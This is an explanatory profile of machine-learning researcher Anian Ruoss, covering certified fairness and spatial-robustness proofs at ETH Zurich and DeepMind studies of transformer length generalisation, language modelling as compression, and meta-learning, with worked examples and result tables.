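# Anian Ruoss: from ETH Zurich to research at Google DeepMind

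## Who is Anian Ruoss, and what does the record show of the career?

Anian Ruoss is a machine-learning researcher who wrote a master's thesis at ETH Zurich, the Swiss technical university, and then joined DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that became part of Google DeepMind in 2023. Ruoss's publications run from 2020 to 2025. At ETH, Ruoss worked on mathematical proofs that a neural network treats similar people alike, or that small distortions of an image cannot change the network's answer. At DeepMind, Ruoss mainly studied what the models behind today's chatbots can and cannot learn, and also worked on data compression, chess and tests of AI agents.

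This work is fairly directly connected to AI safety, though little of it carries that label. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) opens with the sentence "Reliable generalization lies at the heart of safe ML and AI." The concern is that a model may do well on the kind of data its developers tried but fail on different inputs. Ruoss also wrote *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024) with 26 co-authors. That paper is about testing whether a model can do things that would enable serious harm.

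### The thesis in Zurich

Ruoss wrote the thesis at ETH in Martin Vechev's group, the Secure, Reliable and Intelligent Systems (SRI) Lab. Much of the group's work comes out of research on programming languages and on checking software for errors. Around 2020, the lab's news items included a programming language for quantum computers, a program verifier, an award to Vechev from the ACM (the main professional society for computing) and his talk on whether programming-language research could influence deep learning. The lab also announced USD 2.8 million in funding for LatticeFlow, a company lab members founded to help businesses deploy trustworthy AI.

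The main source for Ruoss's education is the SRI Lab's table of past thesis students and their next positions. It lists Ruoss under "ETH, M.Sc." with the next position "at DeepMind", but gives no thesis title or date. The rows seem to be grouped into alphabetical batches, newest first. Ruoss's batch falls between one with a student who won an ETH medal in 2023 and one with two students who won medals in 2021, so if each batch is a year, the thesis would date from around 2021. Some students are listed for both a bachelor's and a master's thesis. Ruoss is listed only for a master's, so the first degree, wherever Ruoss took it, did not end with a thesis in this lab.

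The same table lists several of Ruoss's co-authors from those years. Mislav Balunović, Marc Fischer, Momchil Peychev and Gagandeep Singh all wrote master's theses in the lab and stayed for doctorates. Tobias Lorenz left for a doctorate at CISPA, a German research centre for information security. Ruoss's row lists a move from the master's to DeepMind and no doctorate.

### Dating the move to London

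The affiliations on Ruoss's papers narrow the date of the move to a few months. The first two, Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues' *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (2020) and Ruoss, Baader and colleagues' *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (2021), both came out as preprints in 2020 with an ETH affiliation, and the second reached a conference the following year. On both, Ruoss has a general ETH e-mail address, while every co-author has one at the computer science department. In the first version of Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev's *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021), from June 2021, Ruoss has a departmental address too. This would fit a student who finished the degree and stayed on as staff for a while, but an e-mail address is weak evidence.

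The August 2021 version of Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues' *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* still lists Ruoss at ETH. *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, by Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, went online on 26 November 2021 and lists only ETH as an affiliation. DeepMind first appears in the 17 March 2022 revision of the paper by Balunović and colleagues, which gives Ruoss a DeepMind address and adds a footnote that the work was done at ETH. The paper by Delétang and colleagues, dated 5 July 2022, lists Ruoss at DeepMind in London as one of two contacts for correspondence.

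Ruoss most likely started at DeepMind in the winter of 2021–22. The date is uncertain because authors often list the institution where they did the work rather than their employer at the time of posting, and this may be true of the November preprint.

Ruoss's job title is harder to establish. The SRI Lab table lists another former student, Miklós Horváth, as "research engineer at DeepMind", but for Ruoss it gives only the company's name. Research papers do not normally include job titles either, so "research scientist" would be a guess.

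The affiliation is documented until at least July 2022. After that, the record consists of bibliographies, which list publications rather than employers. CSAuthors, an index of computer scientists, has a page titled *Anian Ruoss* whose latest dated entry is a May 2025 paper with several colleagues from the July 2022 author list. A gap after that date would be weak evidence of anything, because papers take months to write, companies hold some work back, and indexes lag behind.

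### Networks, training and sequences

Following Ruoss's papers requires a basic understanding of neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Each neuron, or unit, in the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and usually applies a rule such as replacing any negative total with zero. The paper on spatial robustness by Ruoss and colleagues includes a toy example with two input pixels, x₀ and x₁, in which one neuron computes 2x₀ − x₁ + 0.25. For pixel values of 0 and 0.5, the total is −0.25, so the neuron outputs 0. The network ends with one score per category, here 0 and 0.625, and selects the category with the higher score. Real networks work the same way, with millions or billions of weights.

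Training sets those weights automatically. It starts from random values and uses a formula called the loss to measure how wrong the network's answers are on a batch of examples. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats both steps many thousands of times.

Most of Ruoss's work at DeepMind concerns sequence models, which predict the next item of a sequence from the items before it. A language model is a sequence model whose items are tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. Delétang and colleagues give their models an input sequence x and train them to predict the continuation y. For every position the model outputs a probability for each possible symbol, and the loss, in slightly simplified notation, is

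C(x, y) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x),

where n is the length of the continuation and p(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model gave to the correct symbol at position i. A model that gives the correct symbol a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.11 there. At a probability of 0.1 the loss is about 2.3. Training therefore rewards a model for being confident and right, and punishes it heavily for being confident and wrong.

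A low training loss does not determine what a model has learned. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 has infinitely many possible continuations, as Delétang and colleagues point out, and the data alone give no reason to prefer 10. That preference has to come from the network's design, the training procedure and the initial weights. Researchers call these preferences inductive biases. Stronger biases help when they suit the problem, but they usually make a model less general.

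A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a running summary forward. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, takes in all the available items at once. At each position, it computes how much weight to give every other position and mixes their information accordingly. This is called attention. Attention alone ignores order, so designers usually add a positional encoding, a signal that marks each item's place. One of Ruoss's first-author papers proposes a change to positional encoding.

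### The colleagues at DeepMind

CSAuthors' page *Anian Ruoss* counts 22 papers between 2020 and 2025. Two works appear there twice, once as a preprint and once as a conference paper, so the number of distinct works is 20. Five come from the ETH years and 15 from the DeepMind years. (Two of the ETH papers reached their conferences only in 2022, after the move.)

A stable group wrote those 15 works, according to the author lists in rankdblp, an index of computer science publications. The table below shows how many works each colleague shares with Ruoss, and how many of those have the colleague as first or last author. Each work is counted once, even if it has several versions.

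| Colleague | Works with Ruoss | As first author | As last author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tim Genewein | 11 | 2 | 4 |
| Grégoire Delétang | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Jordi Grau-Moya | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Joel Veness | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Pedro Ortega | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The papers that each of them led give a fair idea of their fields, at least within this collaboration:

- Genewein is first author on two papers about meta-learning, which means training a model on many tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from the data it is shown. One of the two uses meta-learning to explain how prompts steer a language model.
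- Delétang led the Chomsky-hierarchy paper and *Language Modeling Is Compression*, on the link between predicting data and storing it in less space.
- Grau-Moya led one paper on meta-learning under uncertainty and another, *Learning Universal Predictors*, on training networks towards a predictor that works for any computable pattern.
- Veness is last author on four papers about prediction, compression and the handling of long sequences.
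- Ortega is last author on the two earliest DeepMind works, both from 2022.

The first version of the Chomsky-hierarchy paper, from July 2022, lists Delétang, Genewein, Grau-Moya and Ortega at DeepMind in London. It does not include Veness, but the *Anian Ruoss* page on dblp, the main computer science bibliography, lists Veness as a co-author on the 2023 conference version. These bibliographies do not give current posts for Ruoss or any of the others.

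Marcus Hutter, known for a mathematical theory of ideal intelligent agents, and Li Kevin Wenliang have each co-written nine works with Ruoss, as have Delétang and Grau-Moya. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, is a co-author on three. Ruoss has mostly worked in one team with a shared programme, so it is hard to assign particular ideas in these papers to any one person.

### What the author order signals

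On machine learning papers, the first author has usually done the most work, and the last author has usually supervised it. The order in between is harder to interpret. An asterisk often marks authors who contributed equally. These conventions aren't strict, and they become less informative as the list of names grows.

By that convention Ruoss led five works:

- *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (2020), on proofs that a model treats similar individuals alike.
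- *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (2021), on proofs that slightly warping an image cannot change a network's answer.
- *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023), on helping transformers cope with inputs longer than any they saw in training.
- *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), on a transformer that plays chess without working through future moves. The conference version has a different title, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*.
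- *LMAct* (2025), a test of whether language models can learn to act from long demonstrations in their input.

There is a good case for counting *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* as a sixth first-author paper. Delétang is listed first, but an asterisk marks Delétang and Ruoss as equal contributors, and the paper gives both as contacts. By listed order, Ruoss is second author on seven works, including this one and *Language Modeling Is Compression*.

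The other eight papers need more caution. Ruoss is 21st of 27 authors on the paper about dangerous capabilities, tenth of 16 on a 2025 paper about language models and board games, and ninth of 19 on one about using AI to search for large graphs. Ruoss contributed to each, but the author order doesn't show how, and it would be a mistake to read the papers' conclusions as Ruoss's personal views.

The last-listed author gives some indication of who supervised the work. Vechev is last on all five ETH papers. At DeepMind, Ortega is last on the two works from 2022, Veness on four that first appeared between early 2023 and January 2024, and Genewein on four from February 2024 onwards, including the chess paper and *LMAct*. Ruoss's own position in the author lists changed less over those years. At each stage, Ruoss is first or joint first author on at least one paper, while someone else in the group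 led several others.

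## What did Ruoss work on in Martin Vechev's lab?

In his five papers from ETH Zurich, Ruoss tried to replace testing with proof. Four compute certificates, which are mathematical proofs that a neural network's output stays the same for every input in a stated set. The fifth proves a limit on how well anyone could infer a person's race or another sensitive attribute from processed data.

### Attacks and certificates

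Someone can make a neural network misclassify an image by altering it slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers usually measure a network's resistance by attacking it with the best methods they know and counting the successes. But a failed attack doesn't show that other attacks would fail too. In their paper on warped images, Ruoss and colleagues cite four studies in which researchers broke networks that had withstood earlier attacks. Lorenz and colleagues describe the result as an arms race between defences and attacks.

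A certificate covers all the slightly altered versions of an image at once, which testing can't do because there are infinitely many. The prover first encloses every allowed input in a simple geometric shape. It then calculates a second shape containing every output the network could produce from those inputs, and checks that each point in it corresponds to the right answer.

For large networks, the exact output shape takes too long to compute, so provers use a somewhat bigger one that is easier to handle. The bigger shape may contain outputs that the network never produces, so a proof can fail for a safe network, but a completed proof is valid. The certified percentages below are therefore minimums. They also apply only to the stated set of inputs, so a network certified against small rotations might still fail in fog.

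### Treating similar people alike

Many definitions of fairness compare groups. They might require a bank to approve the same share of men and women, for example, which still leaves room for treating a particular person badly. Individual fairness instead requires a model to treat similar people similarly. In *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, Ruoss and colleagues divide the work of guaranteeing this among three parties:

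1. A data regulator writes a rule for who counts as similar. Two people might be similar if they match on every category except race, and if their incomes and other numerical attributes differ by no more than a set amount.
2. A data producer trains a network, the encoder, to turn each person's record into a list of 20 numbers, with similar people close together. Training alternates between searching for a similar person whose list is too far away and adjusting the weights to bring that list closer.
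3. A data consumer, such as a bank, trains a classifier on these lists and uses it to make decisions.

Training alone guarantees nothing, so the proof comes afterwards. For a person x with the list z = f(x), the producer computes a radius

ε = max ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖∞, over every x′ similar to x.

This is the largest gap, in any of the 20 numbers, between the person's list and that of anyone similar. The consumer then has to show that no list within ε of z would get a different label. If h_y is the classifier's score for the correct label y, this means that for every other label k,

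max [h_k(z′) − h_y(z′)] < 0, over every z′ within ε of z.

Everyone similar to x lies within the radius, where every point gets the same label, so they all get the same decision. The consumer needs only z and ε for this, not the rule or the original record.

Both maxima range over infinitely many points. Ruoss and colleagues therefore write the rule and the network as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. A neuron that replaces negative totals with zero has two cases, both linear, and a variable that equals 0 or 1 can record which case applies. Standard software then finds each maximum exactly. The method still can't prove fairness for some people whom the model treats fairly, because the box of radius ε also contains lists that don't belong to anyone similar to them.

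The table below gives some of the results. The "before" figures come from the same training without the fairness term. Under the "noise" rule, two people are similar if their numerical attributes differ by at most 0.3 standard deviations, which is about four years for age in the Adult dataset. The "categories + noise" rule also ignores certain categories, such as sex or race. The last column, calculated from the paper's label counts, shows the accuracy of always giving the more common answer.

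| Dataset and rule | Certified people, before → after | Accuracy, before → after | Always the common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income above $50,000), noise | 59.0% → 97.8% | 83.0% → 81.4% | 75.4% |
| Crime (violent crime above the median), noise | 7.4% → 66.9% | 84.4% → 83.1% | 50.4% |
| Health (ten-year mortality), categories + noise | 24.7% → 97.3% | 80.7% → 80.7% | 68.0% |
| German (credit risk), categories + noise | 68.0% → 95.5% | 76.0% → 70.0% | 71.0% |
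| Law School (passing the bar exam), noise | 57.9% → 69.2% | 84.4% → 84.6% | 73.7% |
| Law School, categories + noise | 11.6% → 28.9% | 84.4% → 84.5% | 73.7% |

The gains in certified people are mostly large, but some of the accuracy losses look larger when compared with the last column. On Adult, the loss of 1.6 percentage points is about a fifth of the model's advantage over a constant answer. On the German credit data, the model with 95.5% certified people is slightly less accurate than a constant answer, though the difference is only two of the 200 people in the test set. A model that gives everyone the same answer is perfectly fair by this definition, and Ruoss and colleagues warn readers to compare the accuracies with these base rates.

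The Law School results are the weakest. Ruoss and colleagues attribute this to the fairness term's low weight in training, which was 0.1 for Law School and 1 or 10 for the other datasets. The Law School encoder also had no hidden layer, which may have contributed.

These networks were very small. The other encoders had a single hidden layer of 20 neurons, and certifying one person took between 0.02 and 1.23 seconds on average. A consumer who ignored fairness could also end up with far fewer certificates. When the consumer's classifier on the Health data was a network with two hidden layers, training it to tolerate small shifts in its input raised the certified share from 34% to 70.8%.

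The paper's broader-impact statement, written jointly by all four authors, calls individual fairness "far from sufficient to provide any ethical guarantees", since a model that treats everyone equally badly satisfies it. It adds that even a careful regulator may write unconscious biases into the similarity rule, and that the method fails if a dishonest data producer deliberately learns a discriminatory encoding or just ignores the rule.

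### Warped images

*Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* is about images distorted by moving pixels rather than recolouring them. Ruoss and colleagues describe a distortion as a vector field, which assigns each pixel a direction and a distance to move. The displacement δ is the furthest any pixel may move, and the smoothness limit γ is the largest allowed difference between the movements of neighbouring pixels. If γ is 0, every pixel must move identically. Without a smoothness limit, neighbouring pixels can move in opposite directions, which makes the image look broken up.

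The method first computes the range of brightness values each pixel could take. A moved pixel usually lands between grid points, so its new value is a blend of the surrounding pixels' values. Ruoss and colleagues prove that within each grid square, the highest and lowest values lie on the edge of the area the pixel can reach. The method therefore has to check only a short list of points, and for greyscale images the range is exact.

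But these ranges treat each pixel separately, so they ignore smoothness. The toy network from the previous section shows why this matters. One of its neurons computes 2x₀ − x₁ + 0.25, and a second computes x₁ − x₀ + 0.125 from the same two neighbouring pixels. Both replace negative totals with zero. If their outputs are a and b, the network's two scores are −2a and b − a. The second score is the correct one, and it exceeds the first by a + b. Since a is never negative, this difference is at least x₁ − x₀ + 0.125.

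With a displacement of up to half a pixel, x₀ can lie between 0 and 0.25, and x₁ between 0.25 and 0.75. The lead is then at least 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.125. This is positive, so the proof succeeds without using smoothness.

Ruoss and colleagues then make the problem harder by changing the second neuron's constant from 0.125 to −0.125. The same calculation now gives a bound of −0.125, and the proof fails. But this worst case requires the two pixels to move half a pixel in opposite directions, which a smooth distortion would not allow. To use this fact, the method ties brightness to movement through linear constraints. If v and w are the horizontal movements of the two pixels, then x₀ ≤ 0.125 + 0.25v and x₁ ≥ 0.5 + 0.5w. Substituting these gives

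lead ≥ 0.25 + 0.5w − 0.25v = 0.25 + 0.25w + 0.25(w − v).

If v and w can each be anything from −0.5 to 0.5, the minimum is still −0.125. But with γ = 0.25, w − v cannot fall below −0.25, so the bound becomes 0.25 − 0.125 − 0.0625 = 0.0625 and the proof succeeds.

On real images the effect can be large. For one small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the certified share of 100 test images rose from 6% to 77% at a displacement of 0.4 pixels. Two details of this result are important:

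- **The 77% is for a much narrower set of distortions.** It uses γ = 0.001, so neighbouring pixels move almost identically. At γ = 0.1 the figure is 40%.
- **The 6% says more about the prover than about the network.** It comes from DeepPoly, a fast but approximate prover that members of the lab had built. A slower mixed-integer prover certified 89% of the images for the same network with no smoothness limit, and 99% at γ = 0.001.

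Scale was the main limitation. The largest network in the paper had 108,000 neurons and classified small colour photographs. With a displacement of 0.4 pixels and γ = 0.1, the slower prover certified 89% of the images but averaged almost 20 minutes per image. Ruoss and colleagues did not try to certify networks for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, because no available network was both accurate and provably robust enough. The method also could not handle rotations, because even a small rotation moves the outer pixels a long way and moves neighbouring pixels near the centre in very different directions.

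Ruoss and his coauthors note in the paper's ethics statement that a robustness proof does not depend on what the network is for, so the same method could certify a self-driving car or a weaponized drone. They also expect that the method could help companies comply with regulations or quality standards.

### Three papers led by colleagues

Ruoss is second author on the other three papers. Lorenz and colleagues built the first prover for networks that classify point clouds, the sets of points in space that a car's laser scanner produces. Rotation moves each point along a curve, so the method replaces the curve with a straight line and a proven limit on the error. For rotations of up to 60° either way around the vertical axis, it certified 95.7% of the objects that the network had classified correctly, in a sample of 100 objects with 64 points each. It did this by cutting the range into 2° slices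 and proving each one separately. Rotating around three axes multiplies the number of slices, and the certified share was 58.7% for rotations of just 5°. The share also fell for larger clouds, from 93.5% at 64 points to 37.1% at 1,024 for 3° rotations without slicing.

*Fair Normalizing Flows* deals with fairness between groups. Earlier methods trained an encoder against an adversary, a second network that tries to guess each person's group from the encoded data. Like testing against known attacks, this doesn't rule out a stronger adversary. On the Adult dataset, Balunović and colleagues found that one such method held its own adversary to 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, but a different adversary reached 85.2%. Their own encoder is a normalizing flow, a network that can run in reverse, so they can calculate how likely each encoded record is for each group. The best possible adversary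 picks the likelier group. They calculated that it would be at most 61.1% accurate, and an adversary they trained reached 59.6%. Accuracy on the actual task was 84.4%, compared with about 86% for the earlier methods.

That guarantee depends on knowing the distribution of the original data, which in practice has to be estimated. The ethics statement suggests that regulators set up a framework for such estimates, and says that the harm from poor ones is largely unexplored.

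The paper on latent space smoothing extends individual fairness to photographs of faces, where similarities such as "the same person with paler skin" cannot be defined by a rule about pixels. Peychev and colleagues use a generative model, a network that can produce images, to vary one attribute of a face gradually, and count all the resulting images as similar. They then add random noise many times and combine the results. This works for large networks, but the certificate holds only with high probability. For a model that detects smiles, the share of 312 test photographs certified as fair with respect to skin tone rose from 0.6% to 98.0%, while accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.9%. The certificates depend on the quality of the generative model, which may leave out images that a person would consider similar.

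### Improvements and criticisms

The main criticism of the 2020 fairness method is that it proves fairness one person at a time. *CertiFair* (2022) describes networks with 100% certified fairness around the training data that still treated similar people differently elsewhere. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (2023) argues that certificates for particular people do not show that a model will be fair to new people after deployment. But proving fairness for every possible input takes a lot of computation. The 2023 paper cites a case in which training a network with only 32 hidden units for this took up to 12 hours. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) still treats proving fairness for particular people (local) and for every input (global) as separate problems, and classes the method by Ruoss and colleagues as local.

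This criticism is correct, but it matters less if the consumer computes a certificate for each new applicant. The method allows this, and each certificate took about a second or less to compute on most of the datasets. The consumer would still have to decide what to do with applicants for whom the proof fails.

Some criticism of *Fair Normalizing Flows* came from the same lab. In *FARE*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2023) objected that reliable estimates of the data's distribution are possible only under restrictive assumptions. Their alternative uses a decision tree to sort people into a limited number of cells and counts how many people from each group are in each cell, so it needs only a finite sample. It lowers the best achievable accuracy by up to 1.5 percentage points, and its guarantees can be loose. In one example, the measured gap between the groups' rates of positive decisions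 was 26.2 percentage points, while the proven maximum was 39.1.

In *DeformRS*, Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2021) argued that the work on warped images does not scale, because methods that solve linear or mixed-integer programs work only for small networks and datasets. They used random noise instead and, on ImageNet, certified 39% of images against rotations of up to 10°. Their guarantees are probabilistic, though. For general distortions, the guarantees also cover only changes too small to see, because they limit the combined movement of all pixels, whereas Ruoss and colleagues limit each pixel's movement separately. On MNIST, Alfarra and colleagues certified 90% of images for a combined movement of 2 pixels, but moving every pixel of such an image by 0.4 pixels would give a combined movement of about 11 pixels.

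## What did Ruoss and colleagues find about what sequence models can learn?

At DeepMind, Ruoss moved from proving what a particular network does to measuring what families of networks can learn. Ruoss and colleagues found that transformers trained on short sequences often fail on longer ones, and that a language model trained on text can compress images and speech. They also developed a theory of prompting in which a prompt can select something a model has learned but usually can't add anything new. Most of the experiments use small networks and artificial tasks, so it is often unclear how far the results apply to chatbots.

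### Training on short strings, testing on long ones

The Chomsky hierarchy, which the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1956, sorts problems about strings of symbols by the memory that a machine needs to solve them. It has four main levels:

- Regular: checking whether a string contains an odd or even number of b's. The machine only has to remember "odd" or "even", however long the string is.
- Context-free: reversing a string. This takes a stack, a pile of symbols in which the machine can reach only the top one. It piles the symbols up and then takes them off again.
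- Context-sensitive: writing a string out twice. Symbols come off a stack backwards, so the machine needs a tape that it can read at any point.
- Recursively enumerable: recognising computer programs that eventually stop. The machine has to run the program, which may take an unlimited amount of tape.

Delétang and colleagues tested whether these levels predict which networks will learn a general rule. They trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks from the first three levels, using strings of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. They used transformers, plain recurrent networks (RNNs), RNNs with an added stack or tape, and LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that can also learn to count. The table shows the percentage of correct symbols on the longer strings for the best training run. Guessing would score 50%, and they counted 90% as success.

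| Task | Level | RNN | RNN + stack | RNN + tape | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | Regular | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.0 |
| Reverse a string | Context-free | 62.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 |
| Write a string twice | Context-sensitive | 50.3 | 52.8 | 100.0 | 57.6 | 52.8 |

The RNNs mostly followed the hierarchy. The plain RNN solved all four regular tasks and none above them. With a stack, it also solved three of the four context-free tasks, and with a tape, it also solved four of the seven context-sensitive ones. Delétang and colleagues found that the stack network reversed strings by the textbook method, adding symbols to the stack until the input ended and then removing them one by one. No network learned to multiply binary numbers.

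The transformer did not fit the hierarchy. It solved only two of the 15 tasks. One requires only comparing the first and last symbols, and the other is sorting, where the order of the input doesn't matter. More training data did not help, even though the models had enough capacity to fit the training strings perfectly.

These results leave open whether today's language models can reverse a long string. The models in the study were small and learned a single task from scratch, and in the main experiments they could not read back their own output. A chatbot can read its own output and use it as working memory, and many chatbots can also run code. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, cite later work by Schuurmans and colleagues arguing that language models are in principle universal computers. That is weak evidence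 about what models learn in practice, because RNNs are also universal in principle, given unlimited time and numerical precision, and plain RNNs still failed every task above the lowest level.

Delétang and colleagues also suggested that their results might imply hard limits on what larger models and more data can achieve. That goes well beyond the experiments, which included no large models. The researchers acknowledged that a network's failure might be due to their training method, and that success up to length 500 doesn't prove success at every length.

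### Random positions

One likely cause of the transformer's failures was its positional encoding. If the training strings have at most 40 symbols, the transformer is never trained on the encoding for position 41. Delétang and colleagues found that activity in the network's first layer looked similar for strings of 40 and 50 symbols but completely different for strings of 150.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, proposed a simple remedy:

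1. Choose a maximum position far above any length the model will meet. They used 2,048.
2. For each batch of strings with n symbols, draw n different whole numbers at random between 1 and 2,048.
3. Sort these numbers and use them as the positions.

A five-symbol string might get positions 87, 412, 413, 1,290 and 1,966, and the next batch would get different ones. The positions still give the order of the symbols, but no longer the exact distance between them. Over many batches the transformer trains on positions from the whole range, so a string of 500 symbols no longer contains positions it hasn't trained on.

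Ruoss and colleagues trained 6,000 models on the same 15 tasks and compared the best standard encoding with the best randomized one on each task. The randomized encodings raised accuracy on long strings by 12.0 percentage points on average, and by 43.5 points on the task of finding a missing symbol in a string written twice. Accuracy at reversing a string rose from 62.3% to 95.1%.

Still, the number of tasks above the 90% threshold only rose from two to four. Accuracy reached 75.1% on writing a string twice and stayed close to guessing, at 52.6%, on the odd-or-even task. Unfamiliar positions were therefore one cause of failure, but not the only one. Ruoss and colleagues say another possible cause is that attention becomes less focused as the input grows.

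The method also saves computing time, because the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the length of the input. On the missing-symbol task, a model trained on short strings with random positions passed 90% accuracy about 35 times faster than a model trained on strings of up to 500 symbols. The main drawback is that the developer has to know roughly how long the inputs will get.

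Li and McClelland developed a special case of the idea at about the same time. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) extended it in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* by drawing positions from a continuous range instead of whole numbers. They report gains on length generalisation and on commonsense questions. The commonsense result begins to address a limitation of the 2023 paper, which used only artificial tests.

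### Prediction as compression

A model that predicts well can also make files smaller. Storing a symbol takes 1 bit if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, and 3 bits if the probability was 1/8. In general, a symbol with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Without any prediction, a file of 1,000 symbols from an alphabet of eight takes 3,000 bits, because each symbol has a probability of 1/8. A model that gives the correct symbol a probability of 1/2 every time cuts this to 1,000 bits.

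A method called arithmetic coding turns these bit counts into a file. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible symbol a share as wide as its probability. If the first symbol has a probability of 1/2, the coder might keep the interval from 0 to 0.5. If the second has a probability of 1/8, the coder keeps an eighth of that interval, say from 0 to 0.0625. Four binary digits are enough to identify this interval, which matches the 1 bit plus 3 bits above. The recipient runs the same model and works out which symbols lead to that interval.

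This code length is the same as the training loss from the first section, apart from the base of the logarithm. Training a model to predict text is therefore the same as training it to compress text. The connection goes back to Claude Shannon's work in 1948. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues tested how well large language models compress data unlike the text they learned from.

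Their largest model was Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights. They gave it a gigabyte each of text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech, in pieces of 2,048 bytes. According to the paper's table of results, Chinchilla reduced the images to 48.0% of their original size and the speech to 21.0%. PNG, which was designed for images, reduced the images to 58.5%, and FLAC, which was designed for audio, reduced the speech to 30.3%. The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla's figures as 43.4% and 16.4%, but on either set of figures it compressed the images more than PNG did and the speech more than FLAC did.

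These figures leave out the size of the model. Opening the compressed file also requires Chinchilla, which is 140 GB at two bytes per weight. With the model included, the compressed version is about 140 times as large as the original. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Huang and colleagues also say that, strictly speaking, the weights should count. So the result is about what Chinchilla learned from text, and Chinchilla is not a practical way to store photographs.

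Small models did not compress as wide a range of data. A transformer with 3.2 million weights, trained only on Wikipedia, compressed Wikipedia text to 17.7% of its original size, counting the size of the model itself, but it more than doubled the size of the images.

In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) then asked whether a small, better-trained model could beat other compressors when its own size was counted. Ruoss and Heurtel-Depeiges contributed equally to the study, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2025. The team trained transformers of up to about 20 million weights on 165 GB of raw bytes from text, images, audio or a mixture, then tested them on a gigabyte of each type from sources not used in training. The table shows compressed size as a share of the original. The "online" transformer, by Fabrice Bellard, learns from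 scratch while it compresses the file, so there are no trained weights to send.

| Data | Small pre-trained transformer | Online transformer | Best standard compressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 48.7% | 50.9% | 53.8% (FLAC) |
| Images | 28.5% | 28.1% | 26.0% (JPEG-XL) |
| Text | 21.7% | 20.4% | 28.6% (LZMA2) |

The small transformers beat the standard compressors on audio and text, but not on images. The abstract lists JPEG-XL among the compressors that the models can outperform, but the detailed results contradict this. The transformers were also far slower, taking about three and a half days to compress the gigabyte of audio, compared with under three minutes for FLAC.

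The models did well only on types of data they had seen in training. Adding other types didn't help much. Training on 33 GB of text alone gave better text compression than training on 82.5 GB of text combined with the same amount of images or audio. Chinchilla's success on images and speech may therefore depend on its scale, although the two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) lists several uses of compression in research on language models: evaluating models, selecting training data and building compressors. It cites the work by Huang and colleagues as evidence that compression correlates with performance on other tasks.

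### Learning to learn from a sequence

Delétang and colleagues attribute Chinchilla's results on images and speech to in-context learning, in which the model adapts to each piece of data while processing it. Several of Ruoss's papers study how meta-learning, which means training on many tasks, produces this ability.

The simplest case uses coins. A program picks a coin with a random bias, flips it 100 times and trains a network to predict each flip. Then it picks another coin and repeats the process. Memorising one bias would not help, so the network has to estimate the bias from the flips so far. If every bias is equally likely, the best possible prediction after k heads in n flips is

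P(heads) = (k + 1)/(n + 2).

After seven heads in ten flips, this gives 8/12, or about 67%. Such a predictor is Bayesian because it starts with a range of possible biases for the coin and reweights them after every flip. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) had already found, in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, that meta-learning produces networks that behave this way.

Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, made the problem harder by changing the coin's bias without warning. Ruoss was one of three equal contributors. An optimal predictor must then consider every point where the bias might have changed, and exact algorithms exist only for certain patterns of change. The trained networks closely matched two of these algorithms, though nobody had programmed the method into them.

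An agent that maximises its average reward is indifferent to risk. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), Grau-Moya, Ruoss and colleagues changed the training experience so that agents became sensitive to risk and to situations with unknown odds. They argue that this sensitivity can be an advantage, especially where safety is critical.

The most ambitious paper in this line is by Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*. They replaced coins with random computer programs. Their goal was to approximate Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every program that could have produced the data and favours short ones. It gives a sequence x the weight

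M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over every program p whose output starts with x,

where ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and each additional bit halves it. If the shortest program that generates an endless sequence has N bits, Solomonoff induction makes fewer than N errors and then predicts perfectly.

No computer can carry out this method, because there are infinitely many programs and some never stop. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore limited the programs' length, running time and output. Larger networks predicted the outputs better, and large transformers also carried over some of what they had learned to other tasks. The researchers proved that training would converge to Solomonoff induction in the limit if the network can represent the answer and the training method finds it, but they call these assumptions unrealistic.

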